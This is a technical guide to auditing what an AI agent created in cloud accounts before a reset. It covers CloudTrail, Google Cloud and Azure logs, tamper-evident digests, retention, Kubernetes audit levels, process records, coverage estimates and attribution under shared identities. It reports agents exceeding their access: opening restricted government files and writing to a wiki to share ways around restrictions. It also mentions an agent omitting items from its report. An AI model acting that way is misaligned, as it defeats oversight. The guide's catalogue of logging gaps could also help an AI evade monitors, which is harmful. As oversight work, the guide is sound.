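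To find processes and scheduled jobs, the reviewer needs records from each machine. The reviewer can skip a rented server that is about to be deleted, since its processes and cron entries will go with it, unless something on the server has been creating items elsewhere. These records matter more for machines that will outlast the run, such as a shared server where the agent logged in and scheduled a script. On those machines, the list of running processes and the scheduler's tables show what remains, and process accounting shows what ran. The source address in a CloudTrail record can help the reviewer choose which machines to check, because a call signed with one of the agent's keys from an unexpected address suggests that a program somewhere else is using the key.

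The reviewer uses the agent's report last, to avoid looking only for what it lists. By step 7, the reviewer has a separate list to compare it with. If an item is in the report but not on that list, the agent may have later deleted it or never created it, or it may be in a service that nobody was logging. The reviewer should look for the item before crossing it off.

An item that appears only on the reviewer's list is one the agent failed to report. An operator who keeps these results over many runs can estimate what share of lasting creations its agents leave out, which the published studies do not measure. The estimate will be somewhat too low if the logs miss some of the same things the agent does.

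### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

The rebuilt inventory is unreliable if the agent can edit the log. The simplest protection is to store the log in an account where the agent has no permissions. AWS recommends a separate account for logs, with its own storage. A company with several AWS accounts can group them into an organisation and create one trail for all of them from the management account. According to AWS, the other accounts can see this trail but cannot change or delete it, and by default they have no access to its files. Even an agent with full administrator rights in one of those accounts can't alter the central copy. This protection fails if the agent has credentials for the management account or the log account, so the reviewer should check that neither appears in the closure.

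The second protection makes tampering detectable. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* explains that CloudTrail can compute a hash of every log file it delivers. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and any edit to the file changes it. Every hour, CloudTrail writes a digest file that lists that hour's log files and their hashes, and signs it with a private key. The agent doesn't have this key, so it can't forge a valid digest, even if it controls the storage.

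Each digest also contains the hash and signature of the previous one, as AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* shows. If someone deletes the 3 p.m. digest, the 4 p.m. digest still refers to it. CloudTrail writes a digest even for an hour with no activity, so readers can distinguish inactivity from missing files. This partly solves a problem that Nian and colleagues leave open for agents' own records, where a missing phase may mean that nothing happened or nobody recorded it.

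To check the chain, the reviewer runs a command that starts with the newest digest and works backwards. It verifies each digest's signature, then compares the hashes in the digest with the log files. AWS's sample output ends by reporting 22 of 23 digests valid and 63 of 63 log files valid. But the tool can't check the log files listed in the failed digest, so the log file count doesn't cover that hour. The record of a server created then might be missing without any log file failing the check.

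The command works only on files in their original location. A reviewer who has copied the logs elsewhere needs a separate tool. AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation* describes the calculations that tool must perform.

Nian and colleagues rank the integrity of records on a four-level scale, from no protection through append-only and hash-chained records to signed ones. CloudTrail's digests would qualify for the top level, but turning on the feature doesn't check the logs; someone has to run the validation command. Log files from periods when the feature was off can't be validated, because CloudTrail creates no digests for them. If someone stops and restarts logging, the new chain begins with a digest whose references to a previous one are empty. A reviewer who finds such a digest in the middle of a run should ask who restarted the logging.

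Digests also can't restore deleted logs. CloudTrail stores them in a different folder of the same bucket as the logs, so an agent that can delete from the bucket can destroy both. The reviewer would know which hours were missing but not what the agent created in them. The separate account prevents that loss, and the digests show whether the protection worked.

### An invented example

In this invented example, the traffic test has grown into a week's work. The harness gives the run one role session. In the first pass, the reviewer finds that the agent used that session to assume a second role and to create a user account with an access key. The reviewer finds nothing more in a second pass.

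The log shows 41 items created with the three credentials: 29 with the original session, 8 with the second role and 4 with the access key, which a nightly job used for disk snapshots. A search for the original session alone would have missed 12 of them. The log also shows that 24 of the 41 items were deleted, which leaves 17 candidates.

Fifteen of these appear in the inventory. The other two were disks that the provider deleted automatically with their servers, so there was no separate call to delete them. The inventory, which includes a listing of the team's storage folder, also has three items from that week with no creation event under the agent's identities. Two are servers launched by an autoscaling group that the agent had configured. The third is a results file in the storage folder, where the company had not turned on data-event logging. These three bring the total to 18 items.

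The gateway log contains no sign-ups. On one of the rented servers, the reviewer finds the cron line that takes the snapshots and notes it under that server, so the total stays at 18.

The agent's report lists 12 items, of which 11 still exist. Ten of those are among the 15 that appear in both the log and the inventory, and the eleventh is the results file. The twelfth is a server that the agent deleted on the third day but left on its list. The report omits seven items: the two autoscaled servers, the user account, its access key, a firewall rule and two of the snapshots. The access key is the most urgent, because it will still work after the reset.

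| Records used | Items listed | Still exist | Missed, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's report | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| Log, after subtracting deletions | 17 | 15 | 3 |
| Log and report together | 18 | 16 | 2 |
| State inventory | Everything in the account | All 18, among other people's items | 0, but without showing which are the agent's |

The inventory shows that the results file exists, but only the agent's report links it to the agent. The report is weaker evidence than a logged call, although an agent has little reason to claim a file it didn't write.

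Combining the log and the report without an inventory gives 18 items, which happens to be the correct total. But that list includes the two disks that no longer exist and omits the two autoscaled servers, which are still running and costing money.

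## What the logs fail to record

In the invented example, the log had no record of the results file because the company had not turned on data-event logging. A reviewer who knows about a gap like that can look elsewhere. The greater danger is that a reviewer will find nothing in the log and conclude that the agent created nothing. A search could also return nothing because the log omits some events by default, the entry has expired or not yet arrived, or the agent acted somewhere the log doesn't cover.

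### Cloud audit trails

By default, AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure log changes to resources, but not most activity inside them. The table compares their settings, based on AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, *Working with CloudTrail log files* and *CloudTrail supported services and integrations*; Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* and guide to log storage; and Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor*.

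| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | Management events | Admin Activity and System Event logs | Activity log, which typically omits reads |
| Off by default | Data events; calls through private network connections | Data Access logs, except for the BigQuery database service | Resource logs |
| Default retention | 90 days in the event history; indefinite for files from a trail | 400 days for Admin Activity; 30 days for Data Access, once on | 90 days for the activity log |
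| Delivery delay | About 5 minutes on average, not guaranteed | No figure in the overview | Usually 3 to 20 minutes |
| Not covered | Preview services and services without a public interface | Services that don't yet write audit logs | Some events, if the customer exports only from a management group |

Data logging is off by default mainly because it produces so many entries, and AWS charges extra for it. Besides file reads and writes, Google Cloud puts some calls with "create" in their names in this category. On its platform for building agents, these include the calls that create a search index, a session or an online evaluator. Google Cloud classifies deleting an index as an administrative read, and logging for those is also off by default, so an agent could create and delete an index without either call appearing in the default logs. An operator should therefore check the provider's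 list of logged operations for each service the agent can use.

A customer's own settings can create further gaps. A customer who wants an inventory might set an AWS trail to record only calls that change something. That trail would leave out role assumptions, which count as read-only, so the reviewer would lose track of the agent's later credentials. New settings also take time to spread through AWS's systems. AWS's *Managing data consistency in CloudTrail* explains that, until they do, CloudTrail delivers logs according to the last known configuration. If an operator turns on data events just before starting the agent, the logs may not include the first few files it creates.

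### Regions and services

Cloud providers divide their services into regions, and a reviewer can easily search the wrong one. Each search of AWS's event history covers one account and one region, and allows one filter besides the time range. Suppose the agent in the traffic test rents its server in Frankfurt. A reviewer who searches only Frankfurt will find the server's launch but not the creation of the access key, because AWS's identity service has a single endpoint and AWS records its events in that endpoint's region. For most customers, that is Northern Virginia.

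A trail that applies to all regions avoids this problem by delivering events from every region, including those AWS adds later, to one place. AWS's CloudTrail Lake can search across regions and accounts, but it closed to new customers on 31 May 2026, according to AWS's *CloudTrail Lake availability change*.

Google Cloud divides its logs by project and by type. A project's logs cover only the resources directly within it. When autoscaling adds a server to a group, the entry goes into the System Event log, so a reviewer who searches only the Admin Activity log will miss it.

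On Azure, a company can put its subscriptions (its separately billed accounts) under a management group and export the logs from there. Some services don't fill in the field that passes an event up to the group, so their events stay with the subscription. Microsoft says it is better to collect logs at both levels and get duplicates than to miss events.

No provider logs everything. AWS excludes services still in preview, and Google Cloud says that all its services will write audit logs "eventually". Researchers have also found calls that went unlogged. In 2019, Summit Route's *AWS Service Support* noted that new features of AWS services often did not log to CloudTrail. An operator can avoid most of these gaps by denying the agent access to any service whose logging nobody has checked.

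A log entry may exist but lack a field the reviewer needs. Google Cloud replaces some callers' network addresses with a generic label, for instance when the call comes from another organisation's virtual machine that has no external address. A reviewer can't tell from such an entry which machine to inspect.

### Entries that arrive late

A log entry that takes a few minutes to arrive causes no trouble if the reviewer waits for it. On Azure, activity and resource logs may take up to 20 minutes to arrive, according to Microsoft. If the reviewer searches sooner, the last things the agent created are the most likely to be missing.

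Occasionally the delay is much longer. ghoul-ssz's *Google Cloud MAJOR*, an unofficial copy of a Google incident notice, describes a fault in April 2022 that delayed storing new log entries. Some customers may have been unable to see recent logs for 20 hours and 41 minutes. Anyone reviewing an agent's work during that time could have run a search that seemed to work normally but returned nothing.

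The reviewer can test for this by making a harmless change, such as adding a label to a test resource, and waiting for it to appear in the log. The log isn't ready until the change appears. Even then, some earlier entries may not have arrived, because providers don't necessarily deliver entries in order.

AWS says that if a customer's storage is unreachable, CloudTrail keeps trying to deliver the log files for 30 days. If nobody notices the problem in that time, the customer's copy of the logs can have a permanent gap.

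### Kubernetes

Many companies run software on Kubernetes, an open-source system that starts and manages programs across a group of machines called a cluster. An agent with access to a cluster can create programs, scheduled jobs and stored passwords by sending requests to the cluster's API server. On AWS, CloudTrail records the creation of the cluster, but these requests go into the cluster's own audit log, if the customer has turned it on.

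An administrator controls that log with an audit policy, which assigns one of four levels to each kind of request:

- **None** records nothing.
- **Metadata** records who made the request, when, the type of action and the object it concerned.
- **Request** adds the content of the request.
- **RequestResponse** also adds the server's reply.

*We Couldn't Reconstruct What an AI Agent Did to Our Kubernetes API* (Kubo, 9 November 2026) describes a team that had just started running an agent on its own cluster. There were signs that the agent had changed something, and the team wanted to know whether it had altered a configuration by mistake. Because the audit log was set to a low level, it recorded only that a certain service account had called the API at a certain time.

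Kubo gives two causes. The policy did not record the content of requests, so an entry could show that the agent had updated a program's settings but not which setting it had changed or the new value. The team had also run several agent tasks under the same service account, so the log recorded them all under one name. Kubo says many clusters use something close to the Metadata level to save storage.

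This is a company's account of its own system, published on a blog that also promotes a platform for running agents. It doesn't show how common the problem is. Part of the team's complaint was that the log didn't record what the agent was trying to accomplish, which no audit level would have fixed. The missing content is a more serious problem for an inventory, though it affects changes more than creations. At the Metadata level, a reviewer can normally see that someone created a scheduled job and what it is called. But if the agent let Kubernetes generate the name, the final name appears only in the server's reply, which is logged only at the highest level.

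For changes to existing objects, the reviewer needs logs at the Request level or higher, or a copy of the settings from before the run. Recording everything is risky because the log will then contain any passwords the agent stored in the cluster or read from it. An administrator can exclude the content of requests that involve passwords and keep it for the rest.

Even the highest logging level covers only requests to the API server. If the agent opens a command line inside a running container, the log shows that it did so, but not the commands it typed there. Finding a process it started that way requires records from inside the machine.

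### API gateways

A gateway can log only the requests that reach it. An agent with a command line and an open internet connection can sign up with the monitoring firm directly, and the gateway won't log it. Code the agent puts on a rented server also bypasses the gateway, unless someone has configured that server's network to prevent it. The gateway's log is complete only if the operator blocks every other route to the internet, including routes from machines the agent creates.

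Firewall logs can show some of the traffic that bypassed the gateway. They normally include the destination address and the time, which may be enough to identify the monitoring firm but not the account. They may also be gone by the time anyone looks. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue, who has investigated employees' unapproved use of AI tools, says the firewall's record of connections to AI services is likely to disappear first. Her team has many times asked a company for logs and heard three days later that it couldn't find them or had never stored them. Her cases concern employees rather than agents, but an operator relying on firewall logs could have the same problem.

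A request sent through a gateway may not be logged either. For Amazon API Gateway, AWS lists only management calls, such as those that create or change a gateway, among the events CloudTrail supports. The customer has to set up separate logging for the requests that pass through the gateway.

Google Cloud offers servers that let agents call its services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. According to Google Cloud, Data Access logs for these servers are off by default. A call that needs permission to change a resource's configuration still produces an Admin Activity entry, so the default logs should record when an agent creates a virtual machine but not when it writes a file through the same connection.

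### Processes still running at the reset

Process accounting records a program only when it ends, so it omits programs that are still running, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to find before a reset. Programs running when the machine crashes aren't recorded either, according to the Linux manual entry *acct(2)*. The kernel also suspends accounting when the disk holding the accounting file is nearly full, by default below 2% free space. A badly planned load test could fill the disk that far.

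Linux offers other records that cover more.

| Record | When it captures a process | Includes one still running at reset? | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process accounting | When it ends | No | Arguments; anything still running |
| Execution auditing | When it starts a program | Yes, if auditing was on at the time | What the program does afterwards |
| Kernel-level tracing | As the chosen events happen | Yes, if tracing was on at the time | Events that the tool wasn't set to collect or dropped under load |
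| Process list | When someone asks for it | Yes | Anything that has ended; often who started it |

To audit execution, an administrator adds a rule that logs each system call that starts a program. The entry includes the program's arguments, so the reviewer can see which file a transfer program sent and where. But if the agent starts one Python program that runs for six hours, the log shows the program starting and little of what it does after that.

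Kernel-level tracing can show more of this. The usual method on Linux, eBPF, attaches small programs to chosen points in the kernel. These programs can report when a process starts, opens a file, connects to another machine or ends. The operator has to choose the events and install the tool before the run. On a busy machine, the tool can also lose some events because they arrive faster than it reads them.

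The process list is the only one of these records that needs no preparation. It shows each running process with its user, start time and command. It can't always show which process started another, because Linux assigns a process to a new parent when its original parent ends. A process can also change the name that the list displays for it.

A reviewer should start with the list of running processes and find the execution log entry that matches each one by process number and start time. The start time is necessary because Linux reuses process numbers. The reviewer should save the list before restarting the machine, since a restart ends the processes and brings back only the programs set to start automatically.

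A reviewer who looks in the afternoon won't find the cron line from the traffic test this way, because the nightly test runs at 2 a.m. An execution log would show that the agent ran the command to edit the schedule, but not necessarily the line it added, so the reviewer also has to read the scheduler's tables.

### How long the evidence lasts

Some investigations begin long after the agent has acted. Infosecurity Magazine reports that on 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened non-public files. Nobody notified Services Australia, which runs the country's Medicare health scheme, until 10 September, 84 days later.

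The agency would have had six days to save the entries from a 90-day log before they expired. Under Google Cloud's 30-day default for Data Access logs, they would have expired on 18 July. A longer retention period would help only if someone had already turned on logging for reads, which include opening a file, because all three providers normally leave reads out of their default logs.

A long run makes the problem worse because the retention period for each log entry starts when the event happens. If a run lasts L days and is reviewed d days after it ends, the operator needs to keep logs for at least L + d days. Reviewing a 60-day run 84 days after it ends would require logs going back 144 days. Reviewing before the reset makes d small, but if an agent has worked for four months without a reset, a 90-day log will still be missing roughly the first month.

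According to Microsoft, Azure records who created a resource only in the activity log. Unless the customer exports the log, the creator's name is gone after 90 days. Exported logs can last up to 12 years.

The logs that matter for finding credentials may expire sooner than those that record the creation of servers. Azure customers manage user accounts and application identities in a separate service, Entra. Microsoft says Entra's activity logs go back 30 days on a premium licence, or up to seven days for a customer who has just upgraded. The free licence keeps sign-in logs for only seven days, according to a Microsoft moderator who answered a customer on the company's forum (Luo, 2024). A reviewer who arrives on day 40 may find a record of a server's creation but no record of when someone last signed in with an account the agent made.

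Operators can usually extend log retention easily, but they have to do so before the entries expire. On Google Cloud, customers can set retention for most logs to up to 3,650 days, according to its *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs*.

### What the bill reveals, and when

Customers sometimes discover a forgotten server when they see the bill. InfoQ's July 2026 report *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* recounts a case that the network engineer Lan Tian documented. Someone gave an agent full access to an AWS account and told it to scan DN42, a network run by hobbyists. The agent rented five servers with 48 virtual processors each, along with other equipment, then repeatedly reapplied its setup template, which duplicated everything.

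The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. The DN42 community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job. According to InfoQ, CloudTrail records the launch of a server within minutes, but its cost can take up to 24 hours to appear in AWS's billing data. AWS's budget alerts use the same data, so they are late as well.

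A bill is therefore a poor way to check an inventory an hour after the agent stops, but a useful second check a day or two later. It covers all regions, including any the reviewer forgot to search. It won't show an access key or permissions added to a role, because neither costs anything.

### Estimating what nobody saw

A reviewer who has two incomplete lists can estimate how many items are on neither list. Ecologists do this to count animals they can't catch all at once. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and see how many are marked. If half of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about half of the population.

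In the example from the previous section, the log listed 15 items that still existed, the agent's report listed 11, and 10 were on both lists. The log therefore included 10 of the 11 reported items. If it included the same share of all N existing items, then 15/N = 10/11, so N = 15 × 11 / 10 = 16.5. This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. The two lists together contain 16 different items, so the estimate suggests that at most one more is missing. But 18 items existed, and neither list included the two servers that the autoscaling group launched.

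| | In the agent's report | Not in the agent's report |
|---|---|---|
| **In the log** | 10 | 5 |
| **Not in the log** | 1 | 0.5 by the estimate; 2 in fact |

The estimate is too low because the formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an item missing from one is no more likely to be missing from the other. Here, both lists omit the autoscaled servers because the agent never made the calls that launched them. Many gaps are shared like this. For example, an agent may not know what a script did on a rented server, and the provider's log won't show it either.

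A reviewer can test how much dependence between the lists matters by multiplying the estimated number of unseen items by a factor k, which gives k × 5 × 1 / 10. If the lists are independent, k is 1 and the estimate is 0.5, while k = 4 gives the true figure of 2. The reviewer can't calculate k from the two lists alone, but can try several values and see how quickly the total rises.

With counts this small, a single item can also change the estimate noticeably. If the agent had left the results file out of its report, all 10 reported items would have been in the log, and the estimate would have been 15 × 10 / 10 = 15. The reviewer would have concluded that the log was complete, even though it was missing three items.

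Both lists must contain only items that the reviewer has confirmed still exist. The unchecked lists had 17 and 12 items, with the same 10 in common, which gives an estimate of 20.4 items. False entries raise the estimate and dependence between the lists lowers it, so an unchecked result can look right by accident.

The Lincoln–Petersen estimate is best treated as a rough minimum when the same items tend to be missing from both lists. A real investigation also needs an estimate of coverage, and METR made one for the July 2026 Hugging Face incident.

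### Planted test resources

The operator can check coverage more directly by creating test items and seeing whether the reviewer finds them. A script creates the items during the run, using the run's own credentials, and keeps a list that the reviewer doesn't see. The reviewer then rebuilds the inventory as usual.

The planted items should cover different routes. Suppose the script plants five servers launched directly, five launched through an autoscaling group, five files in shared storage and five background processes on a shared machine, and the reviewer finds everything except the five files. The overall score of 75% is misleading because all the misses come from one route. Scoring each route separately shows the operator where the fault is, and the operator can fix it by turning on data-event logging.

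Five items are too few to show that the method reliably finds items created through a given route. A method that finds only 55% of items would still find all five about once in 20 tries. If the operator repeats the test over many runs and the reviewer finds all 60 items planted through one route, the operator can reasonably conclude that the method misses less than about 5% of items created that way.

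These tests check the log-based inventory rather than the agent's report, because the agent didn't create the items and has no reason to list them. To test the report, the operator can give the agent a practice job that requires creating a known set of items, then compare its report with that set.

Planted items can't reveal a way of creating things that nobody thought of. If the operator doesn't know that the agent can sign up for outside services, the script won't include a sign-up, and a perfect score won't show whether the reviewer can find such accounts. The items should have ordinary names so the reviewer can't recognise them, and planted keys should carry no permissions in case someone forgets to delete them. The agent might also find a planted server and use or delete it, so the script should check what remains before anyone counts a missing item as the reviewer's mistake.

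## Telling the agent's actions from other people's under a shared identity

If the agent and its colleagues appear in the log under one name, a reviewer can list everything created under that name but can't tell which items the agent created, even if the log has no gaps. The team that ran several agent tasks under one Kubernetes service account had this problem, and it is just as common in ordinary cloud accounts.

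### How an identity comes to be shared

An agent and a person often share an identity without anyone deciding that they should. For example, a developer starts a coding agent on a laptop where the cloud provider's command-line tool is already signed in. The agent runs the same tool, so its calls have the developer's user name, key and network address.

When a user signs in with a second factor, such as a code from a phone, and then assumes a role, CloudTrail marks the role's later actions `mfaAuthenticated: true`, according to AWS. Calls an agent makes in that session get the same mark. The field therefore shows that a person used the second factor when the session began, perhaps hours earlier, but not that a person made the call.

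Teams also give several agents one service identity, a non-human account or role for software. This is less of a problem if each agent assumes the role separately, because AWS then issues each one its own temporary key. The reviewer can tell the keys apart in the log and follow each with the closure over identities described earlier. But if the agents run on one server with a role attached, the server gives the same temporary credentials to every program that requests them, so the key doesn't show which agent acted.

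Finally, a service may act for the agent under the service's own name, as an autoscaling group does when it launches a server. Conversely, an outside company may act under a customer's name. AWS, for example, lets software vendors work in a customer's account with temporary delegated access. In AWS's sample record of such a call, the role is called "Alice", and only the `invokedByDelegate` field, which holds the vendor's account number, shows that the vendor made the call.

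| Situation | What the log shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent uses a developer's login | The developer's name and key | Whether the developer or the agent made the call |
| Agents assume one role separately | The role, with a different temporary key for each session | Which agent had which key, unless the harness recorded it |
| Agents and people use one session | One role and one key | Who made any of the calls |
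| A service acts for the agent | The service's name | Whose request or setting caused the action |

### One identity per run, or one label per run

The cleanest remedy is to give each run its own role and delete the role after the review. Everything logged under that role is then the agent's, since colleagues have no reason to use it. But creating and deleting roles takes some automation, and the operator has to set the permissions correctly each time.

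It takes less work to keep one role for all runs and label each session. On AWS, the best label is the source identity, which follows the agent through a chain of roles. But the caller supplies this label, so it can be false. In Red Canary's demonstration of such a chain, the caller set it to "followMe". AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* warns that AWS does not control the value, so customers must control how callers supply it. If an agent assumes its first role itself, it could enter a colleague's name.

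An administrator can prevent this in the role's trust policy, which sets who can assume the role and under what conditions. In one of AWS's examples, the user DevUser can assume the role only with the source identity "DevUser". For an agent's role, the policy could accept only the harness as the caller and only source identities that begin with "run-". The roles that people use could accept only their own user names, so no agent could impersonate a person.

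The agent can't remove the label by switching to another role. The switch fails unless the agent's current role has permission to set a source identity and the new role's trust policy grants the same permission. Requiring a source identity can also interrupt people's work, because nobody can use the web console to switch to a role that requires one. AWS advises customers to test the setting outside production first and to give their users a deadline for adopting it.

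AWS says CloudTrail does not capture the source identity label when an AWS service acts on behalf of someone who signed in through a company's identity system. A reviewer compiling an inventory still has to trace those actions through the service, as with autoscaled servers.

Session tags, which are name-value pairs that a caller passes when assuming a role, can hold more detail. A harness could use them to record the run number, the task and the person who approved it. In AWS's example, a user passes an email address and a cost centre as tags and marks both as transitive, so they carry over when the session assumes another role. The source identity is in the record of the call that created a server, but the tags are in the record of the role assumption. A reviewer who finds a suspicious server therefore has to get the session's key from the creation call and use it to find the assumption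 record.

Role session names are less reliable for this purpose. Alibaba Cloud, which offers a similar source identity feature, notes that the session name may change at each step of a role chain, making the original operator hard to identify. A trust policy can require a particular session name, but only for the role it is attached to.

### The FinOps Agent

AWS uses source identity in one of its own products, the FinOps Agent, which analyses a customer's cloud spending and is in preview. People who use its web application share one operator role, and the agent uses a second role to call other AWS services. According to AWS's *Monitoring and observability*, each user's session and the calls the agent makes for that user have the user's identifier as their source identity.

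A reviewer therefore needs two fields. The role separates what the user did in the application from what the agent did afterwards, and the source identity separates one user from another. If Maria and Tom each ask the agent about last month's bill, the log contains two sets of queries under the agent's role, one with Maria's identifier and one with Tom's.

These fields don't separate two tasks that Maria started. The agent's reasoning, tool calls and conversations aren't in CloudTrail either, because AWS keeps them in the agent's internal journal. When staff sign in through a role, AWS says the identifier begins with "AROA", the prefix for a role, so colleagues who use the same role may well have the same identifier.

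An operator who copies this design for an agent that creates resources should put the run number in the source identity and record elsewhere who started the run. A user's identifier in that field would show whom to ask about a forgotten server, but not which run to reset.

### Delegation chains and tokens with an actor

In Google Cloud, a person or program can obtain a short-lived token for a service account, which Google calls impersonation. The audit entry for a call made with that token names the service account as the caller and lists the identities that delegated to it, in order, in a field called `serviceAccountDelegationInfo`. If the harness has its own identity and obtains the token, the reviewer can separate the agent's calls from those of a colleague who uses the same service account.

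If people share a downloaded key for the service account, the log entry has no impersonation chain, because using the key doesn't involve impersonation. The entry still includes the key's name, which is useful if each run has its own key. If the agent uses a developer's login to obtain the token, the chain starts with the developer and omits the agent.

OAuth, the standard that lets an application use someone's account without their password, has an extension for this situation. RFC 8693, a specification published in 2020, describes how software can exchange one token for another. The software sends the authorisation server a token for the person (the subject) and can add one for the program acting on that person's behalf (the actor). The server can return a token that names both, such as:

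`{"sub": "maria", "act": {"sub": "run-0412"}}`

A service that receives this token can record that run 0412 acted for Maria. If the agent passes work to a subagent, the new token can name the subagent as the current actor and nest the earlier actor inside that entry, so one token lists the whole chain. Under the standard, services must ignore the earlier actors when they decide whether to allow a request, but an auditor can still read them.

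The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token has no actor field and identifies only Maria. Even with the field, attribution works only if the receiving service logs it. An operator should make one test call and check that the field appears in the log entry before relying on it.

Since 2025, the large cloud providers have also offered identities made for agents. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID registers an agent in the customer's directory as a separate type of identity, with a person as its sponsor. AWS's AgentCore Identity gives an agent a workload identity and can issue it a token that represents both the agent and the user it is working for. Google Cloud can give an agent on its hosting platform its own identity instead of a service account that other software may share.

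These products cover much of what an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine recommends: a unique identity for each agent, a named owner, an approval record and a list of the agent's credentials. However, "each agent" usually means each deployed application, which may run hundreds of times a day. An operator taking inventory before a reset therefore still needs a session or label for a particular run to tell what it created. The products also don't help when a developer's coding agent uses the login already on the laptop.

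### Ranking the evidence when nobody set up a label

Many reviewers will learn only after the run that the agent shared an identity with other people. They then have to rely on whatever the log recorded, and some of its fields are more trustworthy than others.

| Evidence | Who supplies it | What it can establish | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity fields and key identifiers | The provider or its sign-in service | Which credential signed the call | Several people or agents hold the credential |
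| Network address | The network connection | Which machine or network the call came from | They share a machine or an exit to the internet |
| Timing against the harness transcript | The provider's clock and the harness's | Whether the agent was running a command that could have made the call | The role is busy, or a script acts later |
| Session names, client strings, tags and resource names | The caller | What the caller wrote | The caller wrote something false or copied it |

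The strongest evidence comes from fields that the caller can't edit. IAM Identity Center, AWS's sign-in service for company staff, logs a unique user identifier that never changes, according to AWS's *CloudTrail use cases for IAM Identity Center*. This rules out other members of staff, but if the agent used Maria's login, its calls and hers carry the same identifier. The time AWS issued the credentials can help separate the two. If Maria signed in at 9 a.m. and started the agent from a fresh sign-in at 11, the two sessions' credentials have different issue times.

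A call's network address is better evidence that the agent didn't make the call than that it did. If the agent runs in a data centre and the call came from the office network, the agent almost certainly didn't make it, unless it had access to a machine there. But a call from the agent's machine may have been made by a colleague who had logged in to it.

The least reliable evidence is text that the caller chose, such as the client string, which normally identifies the software that sent a request. Any program can send a different string. An agent can also mislead a reviewer without trying to, because its calls through the developer's command-line tool have the same string as the developer's own calls. AWS uses the string in a worked example to conclude that a request came from the web console, which is reasonable for ordinary software.

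Even in a log that the agent can't edit, tags and resource names are also only the caller's claims, like the server name "payroll-backup" earlier.

### How much a match in time proves

The harness transcript records when the agent ran each command. If a creation call appears in the provider's log a few seconds later, the agent probably made it, but a colleague using the same role might have happened to make it then.

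Suppose a colleague makes an average of 6 creation calls an hour, at random times. A window of t hours then contains 6t of these calls on average, and the chance that it contains at least one is 1 − e^(−6t). For a two-minute window, the average is 0.2 calls and the chance is about 18%. For a ten-second window, the average is 0.017 calls and the chance is 1.7%.

The reviewer wants a different probability, the probability that a call found in the window is the agent's. This also depends on how likely the agent's command was to create something. Let p be that likelihood before anyone checks the log, and m the average number of the colleague's calls in the window. If the log is certain to contain any call the agent made, and the reviewer finds exactly one call in the window, the probability that it is the agent's is p / (p + (1 − p)m).

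| Likelihood that the command created something | Two-minute window | Ten-second window |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, such as an install script that may or may not rent a server | 83% | 98% |
| 10%, such as a script that normally only runs tests | 36% | 87% |

The reviewer can improve on this by comparing the type of call. If the call created a server, and only one in six of the colleague's creations is a server, the relevant rate is one an hour. For the test script and a ten-second window, the probability then rises from 87% to 98%, provided the script would have created a server.

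An accidental match becomes more likely as the number of windows grows. If the agent ran 40 such commands and the reviewer searches the ten seconds after each one, there is about a 49% chance that at least one of the colleague's calls falls in a window. If the windows are two minutes long and don't overlap, the reviewer should expect about eight accidental matches.

People's calls tend to come in bursts rather than at random. A colleague who runs a deployment script may create 30 things in a minute and nothing else all day, so the formula understates the risk during that minute and overstates it for the rest of the day. The reviewer should look at how busy the role was around the time in question instead of using a daily average.

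A narrow window also requires the transcript's and the log's clocks to agree. The reviewer can check this with a few calls that are certainly the agent's, such as ones that contain a long random name from the transcript. If the log is consistently three seconds ahead, the reviewer can subtract three seconds from every entry. Delayed work is harder to attribute. For example, the cron job in the traffic test runs at 2 a.m., when the transcript may have no entries, so the reviewer has to match its calls to the job's schedule instead.

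None of this is needed if the harness saves the identifier that AWS assigns to each of the agent's requests. AWS returns this identifier to the caller and records it in CloudTrail as `requestID`, so the reviewer can match the records exactly, even if ten people share the role. The identifier of a new resource works nearly as well, as long as the transcript shows it in the output of a creation command. The output of a command that lists existing servers isn't enough, because some of those servers may be a colleague's.

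### DSEwiki: thousands of names, mostly one network

A group of independent investigators had to attribute actions with almost none of these advantages. In May and June 2026, AI agents working on web research tasks found a way to write to DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German-language programming wiki, although they were only supposed to read the web. They used it to share answers and ways around their restrictions. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* counts about 17,000 edits that appear to come from agents.

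The agents chose their own names, more than 3,700 in all. Only about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", according to Fortune (2026), so a search for those names alone would have missed the other half. Some names also contained dates, such as "OAIResearchMar26". The investigators concluded that each agent was apparently working with a randomly assigned date, so a timeline based on the names would have been wrong.

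The network evidence was better. Addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, which OpenAI uses to train and run its models, accounted for 98.5% of the edits. Azure has many other customers, so this doesn't identify OpenAI. But collusion.wiki also reports that, within several minutes of an edit, the same page usually received a read request from an address attributed to ChatGPT's tool for fetching web pages. These pairs are less likely to be coincidences than they would be on a busy site, because DSEwiki had received only 20 other edits in ten years.

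These records still fitted two explanations. OpenAI might have been running the agents itself, or a customer might have been running OpenAI's models on rented Azure machines. The investigators thought the first more likely, partly because running thousands of agents for six weeks would have been unusual and expensive for an outsider. They also found visits from addresses registered to OpenAI, starting a day before the agents' activity fell sharply.

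ABC Color's *Agentes de OpenAI usaron una web alemana para comunicarse entre ellos* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson did not confirm that the agents were the company's when the findings came out in early September. OpenAI has since confirmed it publicly, according to *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), so the investigators had identified the right company from outside.

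They could not do the same for individual runs. The number of names can differ from the number of agents, because one agent can use two names and two agents can choose the same name. Matching a name to a run would require OpenAI's internal transcripts.

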